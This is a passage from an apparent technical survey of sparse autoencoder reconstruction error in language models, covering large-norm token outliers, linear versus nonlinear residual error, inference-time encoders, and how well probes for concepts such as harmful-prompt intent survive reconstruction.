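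Qwen's large-norm tokens have high squared error but low relative error. Delisle and Tan's cutoff for a large norm in that model is 2,847.5, so the tokens' average squared error of 21,004 is less than 0.3% of their squared norm. They belong at the top of a list sorted by squared error and probably near the bottom of one sorted by relative error. Neither list is enough alone, because the evidence on first-position tokens suggests that small relative errors on such tokens can still damage the model's predictions.

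The same measurements show how a few tokens can account for most of an improvement. Routing PC1 around the SAE reduced Qwen's content FVU by 34%. The error fell by 88% on large-norm tokens, which accounted for 67% of the total reduction, but by only 15% on ordinary tokens. Someone who cares about ordinary text should therefore expect less than half of the overall improvement in Qwen. In Pythia-1.4B, large-norm tokens accounted for 47% of the reduction.

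### An FVE of 0.77 and an FVE of −184

Naihin and Stambler subtracted the decoder bias from each activation, then split the tokens into four equal groups by norm. They scored their SAEs for layer 18 of Qwen3-8B on each group. The overall scores are averages of three training runs, and the group scores come from one run.

| Tokens | Standard encoder | One shared exponent | One exponent per latent |
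|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 0.738 | 0.732 | 0.733 |
| Second quarter | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.762 |
| Third quarter | 0.778 | 0.777 | 0.778 |
| Longest quarter | −183.5 | 0.329 | 0.252 |
| Overall | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |

The overall scores are almost identical, but the standard SAE fails on the longest quarter. An independently trained SAE from Karvonen and colleagues also fails there, scoring −136, so the problem isn't specific to one training run. Even the two cosine encoders, which do far better, explain much less of the variance in that quarter than in the other three.

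The FVE scores in the first column can't all have been computed over the same tokens with the same denominator. If they had been, the overall FVE would be the average of the group scores, about −45, because the groups are equal in size. Naihin and Stambler explain in a footnote that they divide each quarter's error by the variance within that quarter, which they say is small for the longest tokens compared with the overall variance.

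It would have to be extremely small. Let $V_4$ be the average squared distance of the longest quarter's tokens from their own mean, and let $\bar V$ be the corresponding figure for all tokens around the overall mean. The longest quarter's mean squared error is $184.5\,V_4$, which adds a quarter of that, $46.1\,V_4$, to the overall MSE. An overall FVE of 0.77 means that the overall MSE is $0.23\,\bar V$. The two scores are therefore compatible only if

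$$V_4 \le \frac{0.23}{46.1}\,\bar V \approx 0.005\,\bar V$$

Delisle and Tan's measurements of the same model and layer make the footnote's explanation unlikely. In their text, about 0.8% of tokens had extreme norms, and PC1 accounted for 99% of the variance. Those outliers would all fall in the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, making them four times as common there as in the whole sample. The variance within that quarter would then be about four times the overall variance, rather than under 0.5% of it. For the footnote's explanation to work, the outliers in Delisle and Tan's Wikipedia text would have to be very different from those in Naihin and Stambler's web text.

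The overall score may leave out tokens that the quartile scores include. Alternatively, Naihin and Stambler, who describe the overall score as "computed per token and aggregated", may have averaged ratios in a way that gave the outliers less weight. The paper doesn't state which tokens each score covers, so the discrepancy remains unresolved.

The quartile score also doesn't show how many tokens the SAE gets wrong. Enormous errors on a few outliers could produce a score of −184 even if the SAE reconstructed the rest of the quarter well. The paper's appendix offers some evidence of this. The latents found only in the standard SAE fire on activations with a mean norm of 9,689, 48 times the average of the sampled tokens. Separate scores for the 1% and 0.1% of tokens with the largest activation norms would help show whether outliers explain the result.

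Dividing by a group's own variance can give a good reconstruction a very low score. Suppose the activations in a group of outliers each have norm 3,000 and lie an average squared distance of 900 from the group's mean. An SAE that reconstructs each one with an error of length 60 is off by 2% of the norm, but its squared error is 3,600 and its FVE is −3. Low variance does not fully explain Naihin and Stambler's result, because the standard SAE's reconstructions in the longest quarter had 9.5 times the norm of the activations. But a negative FVE alone cannot distinguish a bad reconstruction from a good one in a low-variance group, so a group's FVE should be reported with its relative error.

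### Position in the text

Lieberum and colleagues found that early tokens are easier to reconstruct, which led Engels and colleagues to score only tokens after position 200. Gao and colleagues used 64-token contexts, so they scored none of the same positions. Even with the same model and formula, the Engels and Gao scores would describe different parts of a text.

Dooms and Wilhelm point out that a language model's activation depends only on its own token and those before it, which may help explain the difference. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are at most 50,257 possible activations one position after the start token and about 2.5 billion at the next position. An SAE is therefore trained on the same early activations many times, while most later ones are new.

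Later positions don't always have a higher FVU, though. For a released Pythia-160M SAE, Delisle and Tan measured a content FVU of 20.3% with contexts of 128 tokens and 19.1% with contexts of 512, excluding the first position. The longer contexts contain many more late tokens, so if FVU rose strongly with position, it should have been higher for them. This test is only indirect, because the averages mix early and late tokens. The error can also grow while the FVU falls, if the variance grows faster.

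Plotting error against token position tests the effect directly. The bins of positions can double in width (2–3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on), because the number of earlier tokens grows fastest, in proportion, near the start. Plotting the variance at each position as well shows whether a change in FVU comes from the error or from the variance it is divided by.

### Rare tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm tested how token frequency affects reconstruction error in a released set of SAEs for GPT-2. They gave the model single tokens, each preceded only by the start token, and measured the squared error at layers 5, 8 and 11. The error was lower for tokens that occur more often in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Common tokens also activated fewer latents.

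They attribute this to extremely unbalanced training data. Many short sequences of tokens occur more than a million times as often as others, and a network trained to minimize average squared error can reduce it most by fitting the most frequent sequences. The effect was weaker for pairs of tokens, perhaps because even a rare pair can consist of two common tokens.

To reduce the imbalance, Dooms and Wilhelm added a table with one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary:

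$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

Here $t$ is the current token. The table supplies a typical activation for that token, so the latents can represent its context. In Pythia-1.4B, splicing in an ordinary TopK SAE at layer 12 raised the model's loss by 7.6%, compared with 4.5% for the version with the table. At layer 20 the increases were 15.5% and 12.1%. The SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, and L0 doesn't count the extra vector from the table. These losses are averages over all tokens, so they don't show whether rare tokens improved most.

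The frequency test used isolated tokens. In running text, a rare word has context, which may make its activation easier or harder to reconstruct. Dooms and Wilhelm found that the last three tokens are generally enough to approximate GPT-2's activations, which suggests that short sequences matter in longer texts too. However, they measured this with cosine similarity, which a mean shared across activations can inflate.

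A direct test would group the tokens of ordinary documents by how often each occurs in the SAE's training data, with each group covering a tenfold range of frequency. The evaluator should compare tokens at similar positions, since frequency and position may be related. The groups of rare tokens will require many documents, because a random sample contains few such tokens.

### The same hard tokens at every size

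A larger dictionary might be expected to fix the tokens on which a smaller one fails. Engels and colleagues tested this with Gemma Scope SAEs of different widths, all for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and all with about 60 active latents. For each pair, they used the smaller SAE's error on a token to predict the larger SAE's error on the same token, with one multiplier $c$ for all tokens:

$$\|e_t^{\text{large}}\|^2 \approx c\,\|e_t^{\text{small}}\|^2$$

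The regression also included a constant term. Its predictions were accurate across the pairs of SAEs, though less so when the two SAEs differed more in size. In a plot of 100 tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, the errors of all the SAEs rise and fall together. Larger SAEs thus mostly have high error in the same contexts as smaller ones.

If a larger dictionary multiplied every token's error by the same factor $c$, every quantile would also be multiplied by $c$, and the worst 1% of tokens would contribute the same share of the total error. With $c = 0.8$, the errors in the 100-token example would become 0.8 and 80.8. The MSE would fall from 2 to 1.6, but the one bad token would still contribute 50.5% of the total.

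Engels and colleagues measured accuracy by $R^2$, which is sensitive to a few large values. If two SAEs had errors near 101 on one of 100 tokens and unrelated errors near 1 on the rest, $R^2$ would be close to 1 even though the smaller SAE's errors didn't predict the larger SAE's errors on the other 99 tokens. Excluding the first 200 positions reduces this risk by removing the first-position outliers, and the plot of individual tokens is further evidence that a few large errors did not inflate $R^2$. A rank correlation, which compares only the order of the errors, would be a stronger check.

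A researcher planning to train a large SAE can use this result to find the passages it will probably reconstruct badly, using a small SAE that takes little compute to train. They can then read those passages before deciding whether more latents are likely to help.

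## Testing whether the leftover error is linearly predictable

Adding latents will help only if the error contains something a larger dictionary could learn. The size of the error doesn't show whether it does, because the same FVU could come from random noise, from features the SAE has not learned, or from structure that sparse dictionaries represent badly at any size. Engels and colleagues call the unexplained variance "dark matter" and measured how much of it a linear function of the activation can predict.

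### An error floor

Gao and colleagues had already found signs that larger dictionaries would not remove all the error. Their scaling curves fitted the data substantially better when they let the error level off above zero as dictionaries grew. In their formula for GPT-4, the part of the normalized MSE that doesn't depend on dictionary size is

$$e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

where $k$ is the number of active latents. With 64 active latents this is about 0.19, so an SAE of unlimited width would still leave 19% of the variance unexplained, if the formula holds that far. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise.

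### Three regressions

Engels and colleagues used the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile and kept the tokens after position 200, about 247,000. They fitted each regression on activations from 150,000 of these tokens and computed $R^2$, the share of variance it predicted, on the other 97,000. Using held-out tokens keeps overfitting from inflating $R^2$, since a regression with thousands of inputs can fit chance patterns in its training data.

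One regression predicts the whole error vector. It chooses a matrix $B$ and a constant vector $c$ to minimise

$$\sum_t \|e_t - (Bx_t + c)\|^2$$

The prediction $Bx_t + c$ is the linear error, and the remainder $n_t$ is the nonlinear error.

Another regression predicts only the squared length of the error, using a single vector $a$ and a constant $a_0$:

$$\|e_t\|^2 \approx a \cdot x_t + a_0$$

The last step adds the linear error to the reconstruction and computes the FVU of the result:

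$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \frac{\sum_t \|x_t - (\hat{x}_t + Bx_t + c)\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

A least-squares fit splits the SAE's error into a prediction and a remainder that are uncorrelated, so their squared lengths add up to the total squared error. If an SAE has an FVU of 20% and the regression has an $R^2$ of 50%, linear and nonlinear error each account for 10% of the activations' variance. This calculation is exact when both scores are pooled across dimensions and computed on the tokens used to fit the regression. Engels and colleagues average $R^2$ across dimensions, so the calculation is only approximate for their figures.

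| Measure | Result | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ for the error vector | 15–72% | Falls with dictionary width and with L0 |
| $R^2$ for the squared norm | 70–95% | Falls with width, mostly rises with L0 |
| Nonlinear FVU | Roughly constant as width grows at fixed L0 | Falls as L0 rises |

The range for the squared norm can't cover every layer, because Engels and colleagues also describe low values in the first few layers and a steep drop in the last few. The finding that nonlinear FVU stays constant comes from the two middle layers with the most released SAEs, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. At four other layers, nonlinear FVU fell somewhat as SAE width increased, although there were few SAEs to compare.

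At layer 20, Engels and colleagues extended both trends to larger dictionaries. They assumed that the nonlinear FVU would stay flat and fitted the total FVU with a power law that levels off. The fitted curve levelled off above the nonlinear FVU, which implies that some linear error would remain at any width. This is an extrapolation, but on individual tokens, over the widths they tested, the linear error also shrinks in wider SAEs while the nonlinear error stays about the same size.

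### Where nonlinear error comes from

An activation is trivially a linear function of itself. Since $e = x - \hat{x}$, any part of the error that is not linear in $x$ must come from $\hat{x}$:

$$n = (I - B)\,x - c - \hat{x}$$

The nonlinear error is therefore the negative of the part of the reconstruction that no linear map of the activation reproduces. It can be large even when the model stores all its information linearly.

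Suppose activations lie on a circle, and an SAE has eight directions evenly spaced around it but uses only the nearest one to reconstruct each activation. The SAE leaves 5% of the variance unexplained, and a linear map predicts only 5% of that error. Yet two coordinates would reproduce the circle exactly, because it lies in a plane.

The same calculation for other imaginary SAEs gives these results:

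| What the SAE does | FVU | $R^2$ for the error vector | Nonlinear FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies four of five equally variable directions and loses the fifth | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Makes every reconstruction 20% too short | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| Keeps only the largest entries of pure Gaussian noise | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| Reproduces most of a large set of heavily overlapping features and misses the rest | 20% | 20% | 16% |
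| Covers a circle with eight directions | 5% | 5% | 4.7% |

Missing features can produce an error that is entirely linear or mostly nonlinear, depending on how much they overlap with the learned ones. Noise can do the same. If the lost fifth direction contained only noise, the $R^2$ would still be 100%. A high $R^2$ therefore doesn't prove that the autoencoder missed features, nor does nonlinear error prove that the model uses nonlinear features.

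### How much predictability to expect

Some linear predictability is automatic. Training adjusts the decoder until the error is roughly uncorrelated with the reconstruction, because any remaining correlation would allow a better decoder. Along one coordinate $i$, the covariance between the error $e_i$ and the activation $x_i = \hat{x}_i + e_i$ is then just the variance of $e_i$, so

$$\mathrm{corr}(e_i, x_i)^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e_i)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(e_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(x_i)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_i)} = \mathrm{FVU}_i$$

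The coordinate $x_i$ alone linearly predicts a share of the error in that coordinate equal to the fraction of its variance the SAE leaves unexplained, and the full activation predicts at least as much. If an SAE leaves 20% of the variance in every coordinate unexplained, a linear regression of its error on the activation should have an $R^2$ of at least about 20%, even on noise.

A higher $R^2$ means that the error is concentrated in directions that the SAE reconstructs especially badly. If the error and the activations have the same principal components, with variances $\lambda_i$ for the activations, then

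$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathrm{FVU}_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathrm{FVU}_i}$$

The $R^2$ is the average unexplained fraction, weighted by share of the total error. In the earlier example with variances of 96, 3 and 1 and unexplained fractions of 0%, 50% and 100%, the total FVU is only 2.5%, but the $R^2$ is 70%.

For the Gemma Scope SAE that Engels and colleagues studied most closely (layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 latents and 60 active), the linear and nonlinear parts of the error were about equal, so the $R^2$ was near 50%. If the error were spread evenly over all directions, an $R^2$ that high would mean the SAE left about half of the variance unexplained. If its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is well below 50%, the result supports their view that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces, but it doesn't show whether those subspaces contain sparse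 features.

Shrinkage is another possible source of linear error, and Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. If the regression only corrected this, its prediction would point the same way as the activation, with a cosine near 1. Engels and colleagues found a cosine of around 0.5, which rules out uniform shrinkage as the main cause. It does not rule out the autoencoder losing more of some directions than others.

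### What the squared norm adds

The regression on squared length separates features from noise better. Suppose $x$ is a sum of perpendicular features $y_i$ of unit length, each either absent or present with a fixed strength $s_i$. Taking $a = \sum_i s_i y_i$ over all the features gives

$$a \cdot x = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} s_i^2 = \|x\|^2$$

so a linear function predicts the squared length exactly. For Gaussian noise centred on zero, $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely and have the same length, so no linear function predicts the squared length at all. The SAE in the table that keeps the largest entries of Gaussian noise would have an $R^2$ of 20% for its error vector and 0% for the squared norm.

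Engels and colleagues checked this explanation on SAE reconstructions, whose component directions they knew. The vector that best predicted a reconstruction's squared norm was close to the sum of the decoder directions, each weighted by its average activation, as the formula suggests. They then ran the regression for 329 SAEs. It predicted the squared norm of the original activations almost perfectly, but predicted the nonlinear error's squared norm notably less well than the linear error's. They concluded that the nonlinear error probably isn't a sparse sum of linear features.

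The full activation predicted the error's norm much better than token identity, the number of active latents, the activation's norm or the model's loss did, so the prediction did not depend only on an obvious property of the token. The exception was the first few layers, where token identity did better.

The error's norm could be predictable even if the error didn't consist of features. If the unexplained part were noise that is larger in computer code than in prose, a direction that represents code would predict its size. An $R^2$ of 70–95% therefore shows that the size of the error depends on information in the activation, but the content of the error could still be random.

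### Synthetic activations

Engels and colleagues attribute the error to three sources: features missing from the dictionary, dense structure that a sparse code can't represent, and mistakes in representing the features the SAE has learned. They suggest that missing features and dense structure make up most of the linear error, and that mistakes in representing learned features make up most of the nonlinear error.

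To test this, they needed activations with known components, so they used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations. They removed some directions from the dictionary to imitate missing features. They also added Gaussian noise to the artificial activations to imitate dense structure, and to the new reconstructions to imitate the SAE's mistakes. The amount of dense structure estimated from the regressions correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and the estimate of the SAE's mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions.

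The method failed on a different kind of artificial data. Engels and colleagues built 4,000-dimensional activations from 100,000 random vectors, with about 100 active at a time, and imitated an SAE by leaving out some of the vectors. With no noise or mistakes, the nonlinear error should, by their account, have been zero. Instead, it followed a parabola as they removed more vectors, peaking in the middle.

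Heavily overlapping features explain the parabola. No linear map can separate 50,000 learned features from 50,000 missing ones in 4,000 dimensions. If the SAE captures a share $s$ of the variance, and the learned and missing features both spread evenly over all directions, the nonlinear FVU is $s(1-s)$. It is zero when the SAE captures everything or nothing and peaks at 25% when it captures half.

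Engels and colleagues suggest that random vectors lack the structure of real SAE directions, which may be why the other test worked. But that test used about 16,000 directions that an SAE had already learned. A model could have many more unlearned features than that, and we don't know how much they overlap with the learned ones. Some of the nonlinear error could therefore come from linear features that a wider dictionary would learn. In the middle layers, though, the nonlinear error stays constant across widths, which is evidence against this being the main source.

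### Experiments on the two parts

If linear error contains more unlearned features than nonlinear error, a new SAE should find more structure in it. Engels and colleagues trained one SAE on the linear error and one on the nonlinear error of the 16,000-latent SAE at layer 20, using about 100 million tokens for each. The FVU was about 0.54 for the SAE trained on linear error and about 0.59 for the one trained on nonlinear error. A language model's explanations of the latents were also about five percentage points more accurate for the SAE trained on linear error.

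Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small. Each SAE left more than half of its target unexplained, so neither part looks like a neat collection of missing features. An SAE trained on noise with the same covariance would also explain some variance, so without that comparison it is hard to say how much structure either SAE found.

Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the model's predictions. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues added one part or the other back to the reconstruction before splicing it into the model. Each part reduced the increase in loss from splicing roughly in proportion to its size, though linear error may have had a slightly larger effect. Evaluators therefore can't treat nonlinear error as harmless and subtract it from the score.

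### Replacing the encoder

An SAE can make errors even with a perfect dictionary, because its encoder computes the latents in a single step. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that such an encoder cannot recover every sparse code, even when a slower algorithm could. The theorem applies when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together. Before the nonlinearity, the encoder's scores are a linear function of an activation with $d$ entries, so they can vary in at most $d$ independent ways, which is too few to match every combination of active features. This shortfall is called the amortisation gap. The encoder also needs enough training to return the best code, as *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out.

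Inference-time optimisation measures this gap by keeping the decoder and replacing the encoder with a search. The GDM Mech Interp Team, an interpretability group at Google DeepMind, described several versions in a 2024 progress update. One of them, matching pursuit, starts with the whole activation as the remainder. At each step it finds the decoder direction that has the largest inner product with the remainder, then subtracts the remainder's component along that direction. It repeats this until it has used the allowed number of latents.

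Matching pursuit never revises the values it has already assigned. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) and the dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The algorithm first gives the second direction a value of 1.4, then the first direction 0.16, which leaves an error of (0, −0.12). Orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the chosen values after each step, so it ends with 1.25 for the second direction and 0.25 for the first, which leaves no error. Gradient pursuit approximates the refit with one gradient step, which runs faster on GPUs, and the team's version also sets negative values to zero.

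In the team's tests, the search gave better reconstructions than the encoder at the same L0. Its results closely matched the encoder's on strongly active latents but hardly at all on weak ones. The team found that a dictionary trained with about 100 active latents could outperform one trained with 20 when both used only 20 at test time. The encoder's sparsity during training thus affected the quality of the directions as well as the choice of latents.

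Engels and colleagues applied gradient pursuit to Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20, using the same L0 as the original encoders. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear FVU hardly changed. They suggest that gradient pursuit mainly fixes easy linear errors such as shrinkage. The encoder's choice of latents therefore doesn't seem to cause most of the nonlinear error. But gradient pursuit only approximates the best sparse code, which is too hard to find exactly at this scale, so a better search might reduce the nonlinear error further.

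### Predicting error from earlier components

The residual stream at layer 20 is the sum of the stream at layer 19 and the outputs of the next attention and feed-forward layers. Engels and colleagues used the SAE reconstructions of these components to predict the error at layer 20. These reconstructions explained 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. Predicting part of the error this way could help researchers who trace computations through several SAEs, since they currently have to treat the error as an unexplained input at each layer.

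The layer-20 reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues warn that this figure may be misleading because the nonlinear error is partly a function of the reconstruction (the equation for $n$ includes the term $-\hat{x}$).

### A replication on medical text

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, repeated the three regressions with SAEs trained only on medical questions and answers. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 with about 50 million tokens and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs. The medical SAEs explained 15–20% more variance. Their error vectors and error norms were both less linearly predictable, and their nonlinear FVU was higher. O'Neill et al. conclude that a narrow dictionary captures most of the linear structure in its domain and leaves a smaller, more purely nonlinear error.

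The higher variance explained is good evidence that specialised training helps on specialised text. The drop in linear predictability is weaker evidence about what kind of structure remains, because an SAE with a lower FVU also has a lower automatic minimum for $R^2$. The higher nonlinear FVU is harder to reconcile with a smaller nonlinear remainder, because this FVU is a share of the activation's variance, not of the error. A higher value on the same activations therefore means more nonlinear error in absolute terms.

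### Dense directions

Later work supports the idea that activations contain dense structure. Sun and colleagues, whose retraining experiment traced frequently active latents to the residual stream itself, also found that most latents active on over 30% of tokens are paired with another that points in nearly the opposite direction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives this pattern for an SAE that encodes a single number. One latent is best if the number is usually zero, but two opposite latents are best if it is usually nonzero, because each can take only positive values.

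A pair like this uses one active latent on nearly every token. With an L0 of 60, thirty dense directions would take up half the active latents. An SAE may therefore do better to leave out weaker dense directions, and the resulting error would be largely linear. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense channel beside the SAE to represent these directions.

Delisle and Tan's PC1 bypass is a channel of this kind that carries one direction. It reduced content FVU by less than 5% in the Gemma and Llama models that Engels and colleagues also studied, so one dominant direction can't account for most of the error in those models. A channel with dozens of directions might reduce the error more, but it would also weaken the claim that the code is sparse.

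Sun and colleagues analyzed the reconstruction, so their results show that SAEs capture some dense signals but don't show how much dense signal the error contains. They explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

### Curved features

Some concepts vary along a curve or surface rather than a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found such shapes for days, colours, ages and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation smoothly from one day's position to the next changed the model's predictions smoothly too. SAEs tended to divide these shapes among many latents that each covered a small region, along with others that covered larger regions.

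As the example of the circle shows, covering a curve piece by piece produces mostly nonlinear error. It may also increase the number of missing features. In the model of Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, an SAE divides $N$ latents among features so as to minimise its total loss. The frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and using $n$ latents for one feature reduces the loss on it to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features that the SAE discovers grows only as

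$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

so a growing share of latents goes to refining common features instead of learning rare ones. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a language model. In their experiments on artificial shapes whose points varied in distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped reducing the loss, so the problem didn't arise. Neither they nor Bhalla and colleagues measured how much of a real SAE's error comes from curved features.

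A noise control would make the regressions more informative. An evaluator can generate Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations, train an SAE with the same width and L0 on them, and repeat all three steps. If the real SAE's error is no more predictable than the noise SAE's, the regressions provide no evidence of missing features.

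## Measuring error along directions that probes and the output layer read

If a model represents a particular piece of information along a known direction, such as whether a statement is true or which of two words should come next, an evaluator can test whether the SAE kept it by scoring the reconstruction along that direction alone. Measuring how much of the error a regression can predict doesn't show whether the SAE kept that particular information.

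### Error along one direction

For a unit vector $u$, the FVU along $u$ is the mean squared projection of the error on $u$, divided by the variance of the activations along $u$:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_u = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,(u\cdot e)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(u\cdot x)}$$

Let $V$ be the activations' average squared distance from their mean, $s$ the share of it that lies along $u$, and $f$ the total FVU. The projection of an error vector can't be longer than the vector itself, so

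$$\mathrm{FVU}_u = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,(u\cdot e)^2}{sV} \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|e\|^2}{sV} = \frac{f}{s}$$

The two sides are equal when the whole error lies along $u$. With a total FVU of 3% and a direction that has 0.1% of the variance, the limit is 30, which rules out almost nothing. An SAE that drops the direction and always outputs the mean along it has an $\mathrm{FVU}_u$ of 1, but this adds only 0.001 to its total FVU.

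The total FVU therefore rules out complete loss only for directions whose share of the variance is larger than $f$. At 97% variance explained, an SAE must keep at least half of the variance along any direction that has 6% of the total, but it could lose all of the variance along any one direction that has less than 3%. At most 33 perpendicular directions can have 3% each, out of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B's activations.

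### Directions from linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a score $w\cdot x + b$ from an activation $x$ and predicts that a concept is present if the score is positive. Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on labelled examples. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction changes the score by $-w\cdot e$, so the FVU along $w$ is the mean squared change in the score divided by the score's variance, and it doesn't depend on the length of $w$.

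The FVU along $w$ doesn't determine how many predictions change. Suppose a probe gives a score of 4 to half the examples and −4 to the rest, and is always right. If the SAE halves every score, the FVU along $w$ is 25% and accuracy stays at 100%. If the SAE instead flips the sign of one score in 16 and preserves the others, the FVU is also 25%, but accuracy falls to 94%. An evaluator should therefore also report the original probe's accuracy on the reconstructions. Fitting a new probe on the reconstructions instead tests whether the information survives along any direction.

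Probes often read directions with little variance, because they can use one part of an activation to cancel noise in another. Suppose an activation has two entries, $c + n$ and $n$, where $c$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $n$ is Gaussian noise with a variance of 100. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives $c$ exactly, so a probe with weights (1, −1) is always right. The direction it reads has 0.25% of the variance. An SAE that drops this direction and reproduces the perpendicular one explains 99.75% of the variance, but the best probe trained on its reconstructions would be right only 52% of the time.

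In the same example, the average activations for true and false statements differ only in the first entry. Some evaluators might use that difference as the concept's direction, since it is simpler to compute than a probe. The FVU along it is 0.25%, compared with 100% along the probe's weights. Both directions are reasonable choices, but only the FVU along the probe's weights reflects the loss of accuracy.

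FVU along $w$ also depends on how common the concept is in the evaluation text. Suppose a concept occurs at one token in 1,000 and raises the probe's score by 10, while the score's variance is otherwise 1. An SAE that loses the concept entirely but preserves the other variation has an FVU along $w$ of only 9% on ordinary text. The evaluator should therefore use labelled examples in which the concept is common.

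The probe must also not have been trained on those examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on at most 1,024 examples of Gemma-2-9B activations, which have 3,584 dimensions. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can usually separate even randomly labelled training data, so its direction may partly reflect noise in those examples. The safest procedure is to fit the probe on one set, choose its settings on a second, and measure accuracy and FVU on a third.

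### Probes trained on reconstructions

In a 2025 collection of research notes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared probes on raw activations with probes on SAE reconstructions at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The probes' task was to detect harmful intent in user prompts. A prompt counted as harmful even if it included a jailbreak, wording designed to get around a model's refusals.

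They used 4,046 training examples, and also tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with jailbreaks that the training set did not contain. Their measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Probes on raw activations scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and just over 0.999 on the new kinds. The table shows how much worse the probes on reconstructions did, presumably in AUROC as well:

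| SAE | Training prompts | Held-out prompts of the same kinds | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Gemma Scope, fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstructions seem to preserve nearly everything the task needs on familiar prompts, but on new prompts the probe ranks about 5% of pairs wrongly, compared with less than 0.1% for raw activations. One explanation is that the training prompts contain several cues to harmful intent, so a new probe can do well on them if the SAE preserves any of these cues, but some cues fail on other prompts. Testing a new probe only on the kind of data it was trained on could therefore hide the loss.

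Smith and colleagues also found that a probe's direction may not represent the intended concept. In an early version of their data, only the harmless prompts contained questions, and one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. They noticed this by inspecting latents and then normalized the formatting. Without that correction, a low FVU along the probe's direction might have shown only that the SAE preserved information about question marks.

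*FaithfulSAE* (2025) also trains classifiers on reconstructions, for sentiment, grammaticality and news topics, but first averages the activations over all tokens in a text. This makes the test easier because averaging can cancel errors. If errors at different tokens are independent, the average over 50 tokens has a fiftieth of the error variance of a single token, so the classifier may do well even when the information at each token is badly distorted.

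### Probes trained on latents

Most probing studies use the SAE's latents instead of its reconstructions. The two are related, because the reconstruction is a linear function of the code $z$:

$$w\cdot \hat{x} = (W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} w)\cdot z + w\cdot b_{\text{dec}}$$

Any linear probe on the reconstruction is therefore a linear probe on the full set of latents. A probe that can use every latent could in principle do at least as well as one on the reconstruction, but a probe limited to a few latents may do much worse. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives an example, a linear autoencoder whose latents can be rotated without changing any reconstruction. A probe on all latents keeps its accuracy after the rotation, but a probe on a single latent can become less accurate.

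Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on 113 yes-or-no tasks that included recognising front-page headlines and logical entailment. Their SAE probes used logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five kinds of classifier on raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

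To avoid favouring SAEs by trying many of them and reporting the best, the researchers chose a method for each task on validation data and then scored it on test data. Adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average score, although they were chosen for 14 tasks. SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. They gave no consistent advantage when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, and often generalised worse to altered prompts. One latent detected "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored 0.64 when the text was translated into French.

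These results don't measure how much information the reconstruction lost, because the probes could use at most 128 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a similar gap on artificial activations with known features. Logistic regression on the activations detected the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best type of SAE. The activations contained the information, so the SAE's code had either lost it or spread it over several latents.

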